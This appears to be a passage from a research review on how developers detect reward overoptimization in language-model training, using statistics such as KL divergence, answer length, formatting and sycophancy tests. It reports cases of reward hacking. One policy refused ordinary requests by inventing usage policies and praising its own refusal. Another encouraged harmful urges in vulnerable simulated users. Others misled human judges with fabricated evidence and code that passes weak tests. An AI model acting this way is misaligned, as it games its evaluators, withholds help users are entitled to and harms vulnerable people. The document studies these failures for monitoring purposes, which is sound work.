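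DPO-style training also produces other statistics as a by-product. Rafailov and colleagues found that the training loss hardly tracked quality, and neither did the accuracy of the implicit reward, meaning how often the policy ranks a preferred answer above a rejected one once its probabilities are divided by the starting policy's. With IPO, there was no relationship among models of the same size, and a weak one appeared across sizes only because larger models did better on both measures.

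Developers also worry about the probability of the preferred answers, which tends to fall during this kind of training. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality first improved and then declined as this probability fell, so an alarm on any drop would go off while the policy was still improving.

### Language models as judges

More recent work often trains policies against a judge instead of a reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to grade answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these grades, some immediately and others after reasoning in writing. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

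Policies trained against judges that didn't reason followed the familiar curve, in which the proxy reward rises while the gold judge's grades fall. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the results. Policies trained against reasoning judges earned very high grades from the gold judge on both training and test prompts. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these policies had learned a trick. A typical answer refused the request as a violation of the usage policy, made up a policy that prohibited it, and then added an assessment praising the refusal. This worked even though the gold judge's instructions included a rule against answers written to manipulate the grade. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged creative writing on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 and preferred the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

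A curve of gold scores can't reveal this kind of overoptimization. A search for refusal phrases would very likely have caught it, but a study that took the gold judge's grades as the truth would have counted that detection as a false alarm. Ordinary tests of the judges also gave little warning. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge were much closer in their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, although the policies trained against them were very different.

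### KL divergence as an alarm

KL divergence, the simplest alternative to the behavioral statistics, rises more or less continuously during training, whether or not quality is falling. An alarm based on it will go off in almost any run that lasts long enough, so it is useful only if the developer knows roughly the KL divergence at which quality peaks.

The peak depends heavily on the method, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a lot. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy reward instead, although reinforcement learning still peaked higher.

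The reward model also affects where the peak falls, and the reinforcement learning formula implies that small changes to it can move the peak a long way. If $\alpha/\beta$ were 3, an invented value, the peak would be at $d = e^2$, a KL divergence of about 55 nats. A slightly better reward model that lowered $\beta$ by 10% would move the peak to 106 nats. Retraining the reward model during the run moves it further. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to $k$ rounds of training, each against a fresh reward model, by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances $d$ add up. Under those assumptions, the KL divergence at the peak is $k^2$ times as large, or 16 times as large after four rounds. Aouad and colleagues ask the related question of how much divergence to allow for a given number of human comparisons.

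Changing the reward can remove the peak, at least within the range that researchers have tested. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The reference score came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. With either cautious rule, the reference score did not decline under best-of-n for up to 12,500 answers, or 8.4 nats. Optimizing the plain average led to a decline when the labels were noisy. A KL threshold taken from a run with a single reward model would have raised a false alarm in the cautious runs.

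In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced the decline but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate the decline, and that larger penalty reduced performance a good deal.

Even the units of KL divergence can differ between studies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reference score, accuracy on 84 held-out questions, fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the logged KL divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007 nats. A divergence of 0.007 nats per answer would be too small to explain this drop, because Pinsker's inequality limits the resulting change in any outcome's probability to about 6 percentage points. But GRPO software commonly logs an average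 per token, in which case the divergence for a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats. Sampling noise, or a method of choosing tokens that exaggerates small changes in probability, may also explain part of the discrepancy. A threshold copied from Gao and colleagues' curves would have given a developer no warning in this run.

Curves of reward against quality have a fairly narrow use. A developer who repeats a recipe can reasonably stop at the divergence where quality peaked in the last run, even if the new policy is a different size. The developer has to find the peak again after changing the reward model, the algorithm or the way the software calculates divergence.

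### Behavioral statistics beside the curves

Gao and colleagues didn't plot any behavioral statistic, but they mention in a footnote that optimized policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries from their 250-nat policy as "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies", but give no lengths for the policies along the curve. They do report copying, measured as the share of word pairs in a summary that match the original post in order. Training on human feedback raised copying from 49% to 53% for their smaller model and lowered it from 49% to 46% for the larger one. Both runs improved the summaries, so an alarm set to detect changes in copying in either direction could have been false both times. Rafailov and colleagues report how much of the implicit reward can be explained by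 length at each checkpoint.

The most useful data are the average lengths that Dubois and colleagues give for policies trained on human preferences:

| Optimization | Average length (characters) | Position relative to the best human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 278 | Before |
| PPO, step 40 | 683 | Within the best range |
| PPO, step 80 | 624 | Within the best range |
| PPO, step 200 | 496 | After |
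| Best of 4 | 479 | Before |
| Best of 16 | 565 | About the best |
| Best of 128 | 680 | After |

Length clearly increased before quality fell. Von Csefalvay suggests investigating a 30% increase. An alarm set at that threshold would have fired at 361 characters, which PPO passed before step 40 and best-of-n passed by the fourth answer. Quality later fell in both cases, so the alarms would have been correct, but they would have come while people still thought the answers were improving. People may have seen some of that improvement only because the answers were longer, since the crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time.

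After the win rate peaked, PPO's answers got shorter, while best-of-n's kept getting longer. A developer who learned from the PPO run to stop when answers began to shrink would never have stopped best-of-n. The PPO lengths come from only three checkpoints, too few to tell whether answers began to shrink before or after the win rate began to fall.

At three checkpoints, *Better Call Reward* reports both accuracy and a score for how lawyerly an answer looks. Between steps 15 and 45, the score rose from 0.89 to 0.92 and then 0.94, while the number of correct answers out of 84 fell from 42 to 37 and then 28. Both changed over each interval, so the score had no measurable lead time. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy had dropped by 43 percentage points and answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper reports length, citations and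 jargon only before and after training, so its data can't show whether any of them changed before accuracy did.

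## Experiments on output length and formatting

In Dubois and colleagues' runs, answers had at least doubled in length by the time people liked them best. Whether such growth can warn of a decline depends on its cause. Length has been the easiest statistic to study, and researchers have tested several explanations for its growth.

### How much of the reward is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers to each prompt and was told to make one worse, with instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

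| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels matched by always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model: standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
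| Win rate against the starting model: PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against the starting model: longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The labels favored longer answers only modestly, but the reward models favored them strongly. The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt, correlated reward with length among the eight, and averaged over prompts. By the covariance rule, a correlation of this kind makes a policy's answers grow. The bias seems to come from how the reward models learn. Their confidence stayed low on most training pairs, and where it became high, rightly or wrongly, they mostly favored the longer answer. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after the researchers balanced the training pairs by length.

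To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average reward before and after PPO within each bin. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, estimates what the policy would have gained without getting longer. On WebGPT this was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82. That estimate is shaky because few answers from the trained model were as short as the original ones. But a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers to about 120 tokens, gave a similar estimate, 0.03 out of a total gain of 0.20.

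They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. Policies trained on this reward did about as well as those trained on the learned reward. All the win rates in the table, including the 56% and 58% on WebGPT, are against the starting model, not between the two trained policies. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged answers to 500 prompts per task. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the gaps of 1 or 2 points between the two rewards mean little.

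A preference for long answers can't fully explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty from the length-only run raised average length from 98 to 163 tokens and cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by writing more descriptively instead.

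An alarm set at a 30% increase in length would have fired on WebGPT and RLCD but not on Stack, where length rose by 27%. All three trained policies beat their starting models, and the simulated annotators' judgments showed no sign of a later decline. Both alarms would therefore have been false by that standard, though human annotators might have disagreed.

The same team also trained a reward model for harmlessness. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it didn't make answers longer, although the outputs eventually "started to look strange". A warning based on increasing length would probably have missed this change.

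### Length in training without a reward model

DPO also lengthens answers. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it raised average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how closely length tracks what a DPO-style policy has learned to favor. They sampled answers $y$ to held-out prompts $x$ and fitted the regression

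$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the implicit reward, up to a constant factor, and $|y|$ is the answer's length. The fit's $R^2$ is the share of the variation in implicit reward that length explains. It was much higher for the model with 1 billion parameters than for those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and higher under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. The paper suggests that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features that predict preferences.

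This makes $R^2$ hard to use as a warning sign. It was highest for the smallest model, which also overoptimized most readily. But it was also highest under the tight KL budgets that did most to prevent overoptimization, so a developer who stopped runs with a high $R^2$ would often stop the safer ones.

Part of the relationship also comes from how the log ratio is computed. It is a sum of one term per token, and these terms are positive on average over the policy's own answers. If each token adds 0.1 nats, a 20-token answer gets 2 nats and a 40-token answer gets 4, even if the policy has no preference for length. Comparing average length before and after training would show whether the policy had shifted toward longer answers.

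### Lists, copying and missing numbers

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, plotted surface features of the policy's answers at successive training steps. They ran reinforcement learning with five reward models that differed in pretraining seed, and with the average of the five. On an assistant task, they identified answers in list format by pattern matching. Lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but their share of the policy's answers rose to roughly 50% with three of the five reward models and with the average.

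Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a developer who checked only the preference labels would have had no reason to expect this or to count lists. Scoring several answers per prompt with the reward model before training might have revealed that it scored lists higher.

On Reddit summaries, training against the averaged reward doubled both the length of the output and the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared, in order, with the original post. On a news task, as the policy exploited a reward for factual consistency, summaries instead got shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

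These statistics changed a lot, but the experiment can't show how far in advance they would have warned of overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked the surface features by training step but compared quality across finished policies trained with different KL penalties. They judged quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, which had not seen those data. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization. They also picked the five surface features by hand after seeing how the trained policies differed from the originals, so the results don't show how well a list chosen in advance would have worked.

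Tracking more statistics takes little compute. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures format bias by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and by calculating the share of an answer's tokens that also appear in the question. But each added statistic is another chance of a false alarm. If five statistics each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a healthy run, about 23% of healthy runs would have at least one.

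### Other reasons for longer answers

Readers may want the extra detail in longer answers. To check, a developer could have people rate several answers to the same prompt from the current policy, then correlate both the ratings and the reward with length. If both correlations are positive, readers probably benefit from the longer answers. If the reward rises with length but the ratings don't, the policy is probably padding its answers.

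A correlation between reward and length within a prompt doesn't by itself show that the reward favors length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six judges grade answers against lists of criteria. For every judge, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet one group of writers averaged about 520 characters per answer and another about 230, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. Within a question, the longer answers covered more of the criteria, and the judges were rewarding that coverage. Lengthening an answer without adding relevant content and scoring it again would show whether a judge rewards length itself or the content that comes with it.

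On problems that need reasoning, longer answers may contain necessary steps, in which case cutting the reasoning short should lower accuracy. Measuring length separately for right and wrong answers also helps. In *R²PO* (2026), after 100 steps of training with GRPO, correct answers to grade-school math problems still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295. That doesn't look like a policy adding useful steps, although the change was small and the test used only 100 problems. Even this split can mislead, because as a policy learns to solve the easier problems, its remaining mistakes are on harder ones, which tend to need longer answers anyway. Comparing lengths on the same problems before and after training is safer.

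The way a training algorithm averages its loss can also make answers longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace this effect to a division in GRPO. The algorithm gives each answer an advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. It then divides the answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.001. Because this weakens the per-token correction for long mistakes, wrong answers gradually get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones.

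Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with another that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With the standard algorithm, answers kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The corrected version limited the growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. The reward in these runs was an automatic check of the final answer, so there was no learned reward to overoptimize, but a length alarm could still have fired. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a simpler training method, which produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than with correct ones alone.

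The most direct test is to repeat a run without the division and see how much of the growth disappears. The division may also have contributed to the growth in older results, since Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used. It is unlikely to explain all the growth in the 2023 experiments, because training for harmlessness didn't lengthen answers.

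### Length bias in recent reward models and judges

Newer reward models often have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math. For each problem, they had a language model write a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

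| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model was no better than chance until the correct answer got longer, so it was mostly rewarding length. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct answer was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by developers, who had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

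The bias can look quite different in other tests. Across all the answers in a general benchmark, the same five models' scores correlated positively with length, from 0.27 to 0.61. Among 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation was only 0.10. The pooled figures include differences between prompts, which don't drive training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a published length correction cut the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 on one benchmark. Within prompts, however, the correlations for three of four leading reward models became negative and larger in magnitude than before.

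Reward models still show some preference for length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared short descriptions of moral scenarios and found that each extra token in a description raised the odds of a reward model preferring it by about 7% to 15%. But the lengths were nearly balanced, so correcting for length changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points.

A length alarm fires later when length correlates more weakly with reward. In the simplified model from the theory section, an alarm set at one standard deviation of length fires after about 1 nat at the WebGPT reward model's correlation of 0.72, but only after 50 nats at a correlation of 0.10. An alarm threshold that worked with a reward model from 2023 could therefore be reached far too late with a newer one, or never if the answers get shorter.

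### Timing of the change in length

Length growth has returned with rubric rewards, in which a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on medical questions, and its answers became four times as long. Its score on the usual rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the key decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the grading. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the model's answers from before this training, in about 66% and 94% of comparisons.

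A length alarm would have correctly flagged this run, but the extra length wasn't the main problem. Cutting answers by 42% did not change the physician-criteria score. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only for satisfying a whole group, recovered about a third of the loss. With the simple sum, the policy could make up for missing the key decision by adding easier points that nobody had asked for. An alarm can be useful without measuring the cause of a decline, but a developer who responded to this one by shortening the answers would have stopped the alarm without fixing the problem.

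Other studies of rubric rewards also link length to lower quality. *ConRub-Med* (2026) finds that scoring medical answers with negative credit for incorrect content led to better benchmark results than yes-or-no scoring, and its full method produced the shortest answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a weak judge. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the benchmark score kept rising, yet judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model. The policy had improved mainly on criteria that reward including something, and this coincided with longer answers containing more claims. They call this evidence correlational. Whether a length alarm counts as correct in the second run depends on which judge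 supplies the reference score.

Answers can also shrink. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that answer length fell nearly to zero under plain GRPO, as the policy learned to skip its reasoning. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a rubric reward cut average length from 683 to 364 tokens, and the paper warns that shorter answers don't rule out shortcuts. Sycophancy may shorten answers as well. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that a model judge classified as taking the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the prompt and the model that produced the answer.

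The best evidence that length increases before quality declines is still from Dubois and colleagues. But length began to grow in their runs while training was still improving quality, and Singhal and colleagues saw similar growth in runs with no measured decline. So far, experiments have shown that outputs get longer during training, sometimes well before quality falls, but not that this growth predicts whether or when quality will fall.

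## Experiments on agreement with the user and on hedging

Agreement with the user is easier to interpret than length, as long as the test uses questions on which the user is mistaken. Changing a right answer to a wrong one because the user suggested it always makes the answer worse, while lengthening an answer can make it better or worse. Hedging is harder to interpret, as length is, because an uncertain answer is sometimes the right one.

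### The paired-prompt test

The paired-prompt test compares answers to the same question with and without the user's view. Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran four versions of it on five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

| Version | What the user adds | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "I think the answer is...", followed by a wrong answer and "but I'm really not sure" | Change in accuracy |
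| Challenge | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", after the first answer | Right answers that become wrong |
| Feedback | A remark that the user likes, or dislikes, the text under review | Change in how positive the comments are |
| Mimicry | A famous poem credited to the wrong poet | Analyses that repeat the wrong name and never give the right one |

Scoring the mimicry version takes only a search for the two poets' names. The feedback version takes more compute than the other statistics in this reference because it needs a judge to compare the tone of two comments, and Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 for this. A wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

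A count of changed answers mixes up how strongly the user's remark moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two with multiple-choice questions, where a program can read off the model's probability for each letter. For a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $x$ that the user suggests, they define

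$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the plain question and $p_s$ the probability once the suggestion is there. The answer can flip to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a model favors the right answer 20 to 1, a gap of 3. A remark with a push of 4 flips the answer. If training widens the gap to 6, or about 400 to 1, the same remark no longer flips it. The flip rate has fallen, but the user's opinion moves the model exactly as much as before.

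Yao and colleagues found something similar in 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, multiplied the lead of the model's top answer over the runner-up by roughly two to twenty. The post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models, although pressure shifted their preferences no less.

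The results were quite different when the user's remark came after the model had answered. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave up right answers more often than its base did at the same level of certainty. When the user instead named a wrong answer, post-trained models adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with only 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. A developer who ran only the single-prompt test could conclude that training was making the model more independent while it was learning to back down in conversation.

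The test also needs a control that mentions an answer without endorsing it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Without this control, the test would overstate deference by including the effect of seeing the letter.

Even a careful agreement count may combine different behaviors. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three hypothesized modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, although the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from the 14th layer onward. If one mode became more common during training and another less common, a text-based count could easily miss both changes.

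### What raters and reward models favor

By the covariance rule, agreement rises if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher than the policy's other answers to the same prompts. Sharma and colleagues first looked for this preference in the human labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression on these features to predict which answer people had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

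Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The labels also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimization can turn a small preference into a large one. If a feature raises that probability from 50% to 56%, a reward model that matches the raters' preferences scores answers with the feature about 0.24 points higher. At $\lambda = 5$ in the reweighting formula, such a feature would go from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in 77%, other things being equal.

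Sharma and colleagues used prompts about 266 common misconceptions to measure how often people and reward models prefer an answer that agrees with the user's false belief over one that corrects it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. It usually scored corrections higher when they explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These figures are close to a worst case, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

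Even with the same reward model, a policy that gives bare corrections has more reward to gain from agreeing with users than one that explains its corrections. To make predictions, a developer therefore has to score the policy's own answers and can't rely on a published figure for the reward model's bias.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, ran a similar regression on the reward model's scores instead of people's choices. GPT-4 Turbo labeled answers in a dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 features, and the regression was

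$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two answers in pair $i$ share, including the prompt, so differences between prompts drop out, as the covariance rule requires. Training on the dataset moved the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The trained reward model also favored positive sentiment. It still contradicted the human label on 26% of pairs, and rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made such errors worse.

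Before training starts, an analysis like this could produce a shortlist of statistics to watch. Its coefficients aren't quite forecasts, because each one holds the other features constant, while training can change them all at once. If a reward model favors cheerful answers and cheerful answers also tend to agree with the user, agreement will rise even if its own coefficient is zero. The plain within-prompt covariance between a feature and the reward includes that indirect effect, so it predicts changes better, while the regression helps to explain them.

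### Agreement as optimization increases

Sharma and colleagues then tracked the same measures while optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model. They used best-of-n sampling from an earlier Claude model, with n up to 32 (about 2.5 nats), and the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell under best-of-n. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, and the paper doesn't list answer sycophancy among the kinds that rose.

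Mimicry went down with one method and up with the other, although both used the same reward model. The two experiments started from different policies, which may be enough to explain the difference. Reinforcement learning also trains on one set of prompts, and a habit that earns reward there can carry over to poems that the reward model never scored. This can't happen with best-of-n, which selects among answers to the test prompts themselves. Either way, a developer can't use a quick best-of-n experiment to decide whether a rise or a fall in agreement should trigger an alarm during reinforcement learning. The curves also don't show how early a change in sycophancy would warn of overoptimization, because they don't include a reference score for overall quality.

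Newer studies compare the checkpoints that developers of open models release after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on three model families, with OpenAI models as judges. In the first test, a simulated user argues against a correct answer. In the second, the model gives an opinion after the user has given one. The third measures how far the model spares the user's feelings when giving advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

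| Test | Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Disputed answers | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Disputed answers | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
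| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Yao and colleagues found a similarly mixed pattern when users challenged an answer. Tülu 3 backed down most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 backed down more after every stage.

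Preference training may still be partly responsible. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference-trained language models wrote a sizable portion of the example answers, so the models in the table could have inherited the habit from them. Because the starting level is high, an alarm's threshold has to apply to the change since the run began, and some tests have little room left to change. In the approximation from the theory section, the change in agreement scales with $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when a policy agrees half the time but only 0.075 at SmolLM3's 91.8%. The same preference in the reward model would therefore move SmolLM3's rate less than a third as far.

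The table also gives a rough idea of how often false alarms would occur. The runs were presumably successful, because developers released these checkpoints or built on them. An alarm set at a 3-point rise would have fired in three of the nine comparisons. Whether all three alarms would have been false depends on the reference score, because a rise in sycophancy on the disputed answers is itself a loss of accuracy.

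The largest late increase came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of a final answer, rather than from preference training. OLMo 3's score on opinions rose by 11.7 points during this final stage. A real change in behavior can therefore set off an agreement alarm even when overoptimization of a learned preference score didn't cause it.

### Harm to a small share of users

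Averages over all users can hide a severe change. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only "gameable" users rated the chatbot well for encouraging them. When every user in training was gameable, the policy learned to encourage such urges within a few rounds.

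When only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to recognize them from their descriptions, encouraged them, and behaved properly with everyone else. Even a complete change in behavior toward 2% of users moves an average over all users by at most 2 percentage points. Scores on a standard test may not change, because the prompts may contain none of the cues that trigger the behavior. Williams and colleagues ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Scores often did not change even when every user in training had been gameable, and when only 2% had been, they no longer differed from the original model's.

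They also tried mixing ordinary safety data into training. This improved the scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, so a developer who watched those scores would have been wrongly reassured.

Computing the statistic on the training prompts is probably better than using a separate test set, since those prompts contain whatever cues the policy has learned to use. When GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers to such prompts, it could detect the harm in the therapy setting but often missed subtler manipulation in other settings. The paired-prompt test can also help if the program keeps the request fixed and changes only the description of the user. Williams and colleagues built such a pair to show the same model advising one user well and the other badly. But the developer has to guess which descriptions matter, and the policy learned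 to target gameable users even when they weren't described as gullible.

The users in these experiments were language models, and their feedback was designed to be easy to exploit. The results show what a policy can learn from such ratings, but not how often it would learn the same behavior from real users' ratings.

### When people notice late

Behavioral statistics are meant to warn of a decline before people notice it, which assumes that people eventually will. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF training. In one task, the model answered questions about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and in the other it wrote programs. The human judges had 3 minutes for each argument and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The reference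 scores came from answers that people agreed on without a time limit and, for the programs, from full sets of software tests.

The question-answering policy was trained twice, each time against a different reward model. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the checks people had run in a pilot study.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after |
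|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges spent slightly longer on programs written after the policies were trained than on earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests of their own, so they weren't being careless. The trained policies had become better at inventing convincing evidence and keeping an argument consistent, and their faulty programs now passed tests that people wrote themselves.

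These results show that human approval can hide overoptimization, although they aren't a measured case of it by the correctness standard, because the policies didn't get much worse at their tasks. Suppose people approve 80% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones, and a policy is right 60% of the time. People then approve about 64% of its answers. If training raised the approval rate for wrong answers to 65.1%, as it did in the first row, people would approve slightly more answers than at the start even if every answer were wrong.

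People can therefore notice overoptimization late, which inflates an alarm's lead time, or never notice it, in which case a study will count a correct alarm as false. Testing a model on questions with known answers avoids both problems, at least for the kinds of error the questions cover.

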